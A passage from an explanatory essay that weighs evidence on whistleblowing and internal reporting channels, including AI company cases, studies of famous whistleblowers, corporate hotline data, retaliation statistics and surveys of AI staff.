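| Jack Poulson, Google | Inside, then outside | Google ended a censored search engine for China |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Inside, then outside | Google changed internal policies and reorganised its AI ethics work |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Inside, then outside | A recall of two million vehicles |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Outside | Influence on EU and UK online safety laws |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Inside, then outside | Changes to the product |
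| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Outside | Influence on laws such as California's TFAIA |

AIWI writes in its announcement of the collection that in all six cases the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that some change at the company followed. Its entries support the claim about trying internal channels first for only four people, or five if Kokotajlo's 2023 conversation with Sam Altman counts as an internal report.

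The finding that every case affected the company is weaker than it sounds, because AIWI counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect. Cases usually become well known by attracting scrutiny, so almost any well-known case would count as having affected the company.

Three of the six whistleblowers founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases against Tesla and received about £10,000, but AIWI says he remains unemployed.

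Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias, misuse and environmental costs. According to AIWI's *Timnit Gebru*, her manager approved it, but in late 2020 executives told her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. She said she would remove her name if Google told her who had objected and set up a more transparent review process. Otherwise, she would leave after handing over her work. She also criticised the company in an email to an internal women's group. Google said it accepted her resignation and, citing that email, ended her employment without the handover. She said Google had fired her. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that Google was unwilling to meet her conditions. He also said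 she had submitted it without allowing the required two weeks for review and had ignored relevant research. Thousands of people signed a petition alleging that the paper had passed the standard review. Google's chief executive apologised for the circumstances of her departure, and Google later changed how it handles sensitive research and employees' exits. NDTV reported that Dean said he was sorry for how he had handled her departure.

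All six cases became public, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Suppose two hypothetical companies each receive 100 safety reports a year. The first fixes 95 of the problems, and the employees who reported the other five go to the press. The second fixes five, 90 employees give up, and five go to the press. AIWI's list would contain five internal failures from each company. It would leave out the reports that the first company resolved and those that the second company's employees abandoned.

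The 16 anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, have a similar problem. All became public through journalists, so they can't show how often anonymous reports succeed inside a company. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. Those companies may have had more problems, or journalists may have had better sources there. AIWI writes that in every case the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem, but it did not ask the companies.

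The anonymous cases can still show what employees might fear. In one from February 2026, OpenAI's security team had reportedly given a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press. An employee who knew about this tool might hesitate to put a concern in writing, even to a manager.

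### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker chose their cases more systematically. They drew 30 at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower organisation. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields. When they couldn't establish a fact for some cases, they gave a range.

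Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 26 (87 percent) seemed to have a moral motive, at least 10 (a third) had a grudge, and 8 (27 percent) had a financial motive. At least six must have had both a moral motive and a grudge. Evidence that an employee is bitter therefore doesn't show that the report is insincere, let alone wrong. The Delaware judge in the Regions case reasoned similarly when she took a disgruntled lawyer's complaint seriously.

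Most of the whistleblowers made their final report to someone outside the organisation, and between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common kind, and 20 to 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly. At least four people received death threats.

The effects on careers were more mixed than one might expect from the retaliation figures. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent of the whistleblowers, made little or no difference to 23 to 40 percent, and helped 17 to 30 percent. Those it helped include Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement of her pollution case and became a well-known environmental campaigner.

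Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only famous people whose reports succeeded. Just 13 percent sought anonymity, and they say this is partly because anonymous people seldom become famous. They note that a 2019 study of British whistleblowers, which didn't rely on famous cases, also found that people moved towards outside recipients over time. That makes the finding about routes more believable than the retaliation rate.

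The retaliation rate could be too high or too low. Dismissals make better news stories, so they are probably overrepresented among famous cases. But some employees who suffer retaliation sign a settlement and never speak about it, so they wouldn't appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. The sample is also only 30 people. Even if they were a random selection of all whistleblowers, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. By comparison, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year.

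The organisations also differ from AI companies. Government bodies accounted for 43 percent of the cases, and intelligence was the most common industry. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees. The most common wrongdoing was fraud, followed by safety violations, so many of the people who reported it could point to a broken rule. An engineer who thinks a lawful launch is too dangerous has a harder case to make, and the sample offers little evidence of how companies treat such people.

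### Hotline records from more than 1,000 companies

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied ordinary reports that never become famous. They analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The records came from NAVEX, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Anthropic uses the same vendor for its anonymous reports.

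The researchers measured how actively each company used its system, by how many reports employees made, how much information they gave and how often managers followed up. They then compared this with the company's later legal troubles. Their 2018 summary of an earlier version, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gives these figures for a company whose use was one standard deviation higher:

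| Period afterwards | Pending material lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9 percent fewer | 8.9 percent lower |
| Three years | 6.9 percent fewer | 20.4 percent lower |

A standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ. If use follows a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average would use its system more than about five in six other companies do. If an average company paid $10 million in settlements over three years, the company with higher use would pay about $8 million.

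Stubben and Welch found that the companies with the most reports faced fewer lawsuits. Many managers assume that a lot of reports means a lot of problems, but this finding suggests that problems aren't the whole explanation. It also supports treating a fall in reports as a possible warning, as Boeing's directors might have done when use of the Speak Up channel dropped. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that active internal systems led to more reports to regulators.

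The researchers think reporting systems work by giving managers useful information early enough to fix problems. This is plausible, and the timing supports it, since the lawsuits came after the reports. But companies that used their systems heavily were also older and more profitable, and companies with weaker governance used theirs less. A well-run company might both encourage reports and treat its customers and staff properly, and so would face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but it is much harder to measure whether managers are honest or listen to their staff.

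A better test would compare similar companies after something outside their control forced only some of them to improve their reporting systems. The TFAIA roughly creates these conditions by requiring a reporting channel only at large frontier developers, but there are far too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides who gets a reporting system. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested systems in which the organisation punished misconduct only mildly and hesitantly, which the paper describes as the usual practice. Such a system can do harm, and the paper warns that it can also create a false impression that a company is following the rules. Volunteers in a laboratory aren't risking their careers, but the result gives reason to doubt that setting up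 a hotline would be enough to reproduce the benefits that Stubben and Welch found.

It is also uncertain how far the hotline results apply to AI safety. The reports in the data concerned matters such as accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety, which often lead to lawsuits when a company ignores them. A company could ignore a warning about a dangerous but lawful model for years without being sued, so its legal record would look good until something went wrong.

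### The claim that internal reporting is riskier

Some whistleblower lawyers view internal channels much less favourably. In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues examined 102 reported court decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under the Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts. The employee had reported only inside the company in 91 percent of them, only to the government in 5 percent, and to both in 4 percent.

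From this, Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters "face higher rates of retaliation". *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases* (Schweller, 2024) also quotes Stephen Kohn as writing of a "disproportionate rate of retaliation". AIWI cites the figure in its advice to AI employees and adds that raising concerns internally "may actually increase that risk".

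Kohn and colleagues counted how many people in retaliation cases had reported internally, but that count can't show how often internal reporting leads to retaliation. Comparing that risk with the risk of reporting to the government would also require knowing how many people reported each way without ending up in a retaliation case. Similarly, most drivers in car accidents are sober because far more people drive sober, even though drunk driving is more dangerous.

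The numbers of reporters and the risks in this table are invented. Each row produces 91 cases from internal reporters and five from external ones, matching the proportions in the study. The table leaves out people who reported both internally and externally.

| Invented scenario | Internal reporters | Their risk of a retaliation case | External reporters | Their risk of a retaliation case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
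| Internal reporting is safer | 4,550 | 2% | 100 | 5% |
| The risks are equal | 1,820 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Internal reporting is riskier | 910 | 10% | 100 | 5% |

A researcher who saw only the court decisions couldn't tell these scenarios apart. Internal reporting carries the lower risk of ending in such a case only if there are more than about 18 internal reporters (91 divided by 5) for every external one.

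Nobody seems to know the true ratio of internal to external reports. Among the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, first reports split evenly between the two, and if that were typical, Kohn and colleagues would be right. But ordinary employees usually start with a manager. Stubben and Welch's two million hotline reports, compared with roughly 25,000 SEC tips in a year, also suggest that the ratio could be well above 18. These counts are only a rough guide, since they cover different periods and many hotline reports don't concern securities law.

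Kohn and colleagues also looked separately at the 19 cases in which a court or agency had found illegal retaliation. In 18 of them, the person had reported only internally. This adds little to the overall result, because if 91 percent of all the cases were internal, we would expect about 17 in a typical group of 19.

Reported decisions also leave out retaliation against employees who settled early, went to arbitration or never sued. If a company fires an employee the day after they raise a concern with a manager, the employee has had no time to contact the SEC, so the case counts as an internal report even if they planned to contact the agency next.

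External reporting may still be safer in some cases, because a company can't punish an employee for a confidential tip it doesn't know about. Kohn and colleagues suggest that Dodd-Frank's anonymity provisions have reduced retaliation. An anonymous internal hotline offers some of the same protection, but people inside the company are more likely to guess who wrote a detailed report about one model's tests.

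The figure is better evidence for the change in the law that Kohn and colleagues want. After the *Digital Realty* ruling, Dodd-Frank no longer protected people who reported only to their employer, and those people brought most of the cases. Restoring their protection would help many employees, whether their individual risk is high or low. Kohn has an interest in the issue, since he represents whistleblowers and chairs the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigned for a 2023 bill to restore that protection.

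### What AI company staff say

Surveys could reach people who stayed silent and are therefore missing from all the other data, but the best-known recent survey is unreliable. In October 2026, Movchan Agency reported that 82 percent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

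Those reasons fit what OpenAI's former employees said about their exit agreements. But Movchan is not a research body, and the headline claim that 82 percent stayed silent about safety overstates the result. The question covered silence in meetings about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. Some of those people may also have raised the problem with a manager afterwards.

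Interviews provide more detail but no percentages. University of Manchester researchers interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that the engineers could readily identify problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. If this is common at AI companies, teaching engineers to recognise risks will help less than giving someone who hears about those risks the power to change the product.

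Neither study measured whether employees know and trust their company's official channels. The Future of Life Institute's survey didn't either, since it asked companies about their policies. AIWI's interviews covered this, but AIWI didn't state how many people it interviewed.

To get better evidence, AIWI is running an anonymous survey developed with Coventry University. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks which concerns they know they could raise, what stops them from doing so and which channels they have. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

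AIWI will have to keep respondents anonymous while checking that they work at these companies. It doesn't require them to name their employer, so the survey includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion", which could deter the most cautious employees. People who had a bad experience may be especially likely to respond, while the most frightened may stay away, so even a large response might not represent the staff as a whole.

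Employees may also rate a company more favourably than they privately think it deserves. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme et al., 2026) studied a consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 percent of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, the employee raised a substantial concern about a subject they had rated favourably. Even then, employees softened their criticism and avoided assigning blame. An AI company that wants to know whether its staff trust the reporting system should therefore ask them both for a score and for a description of the last concern they decided not to report.
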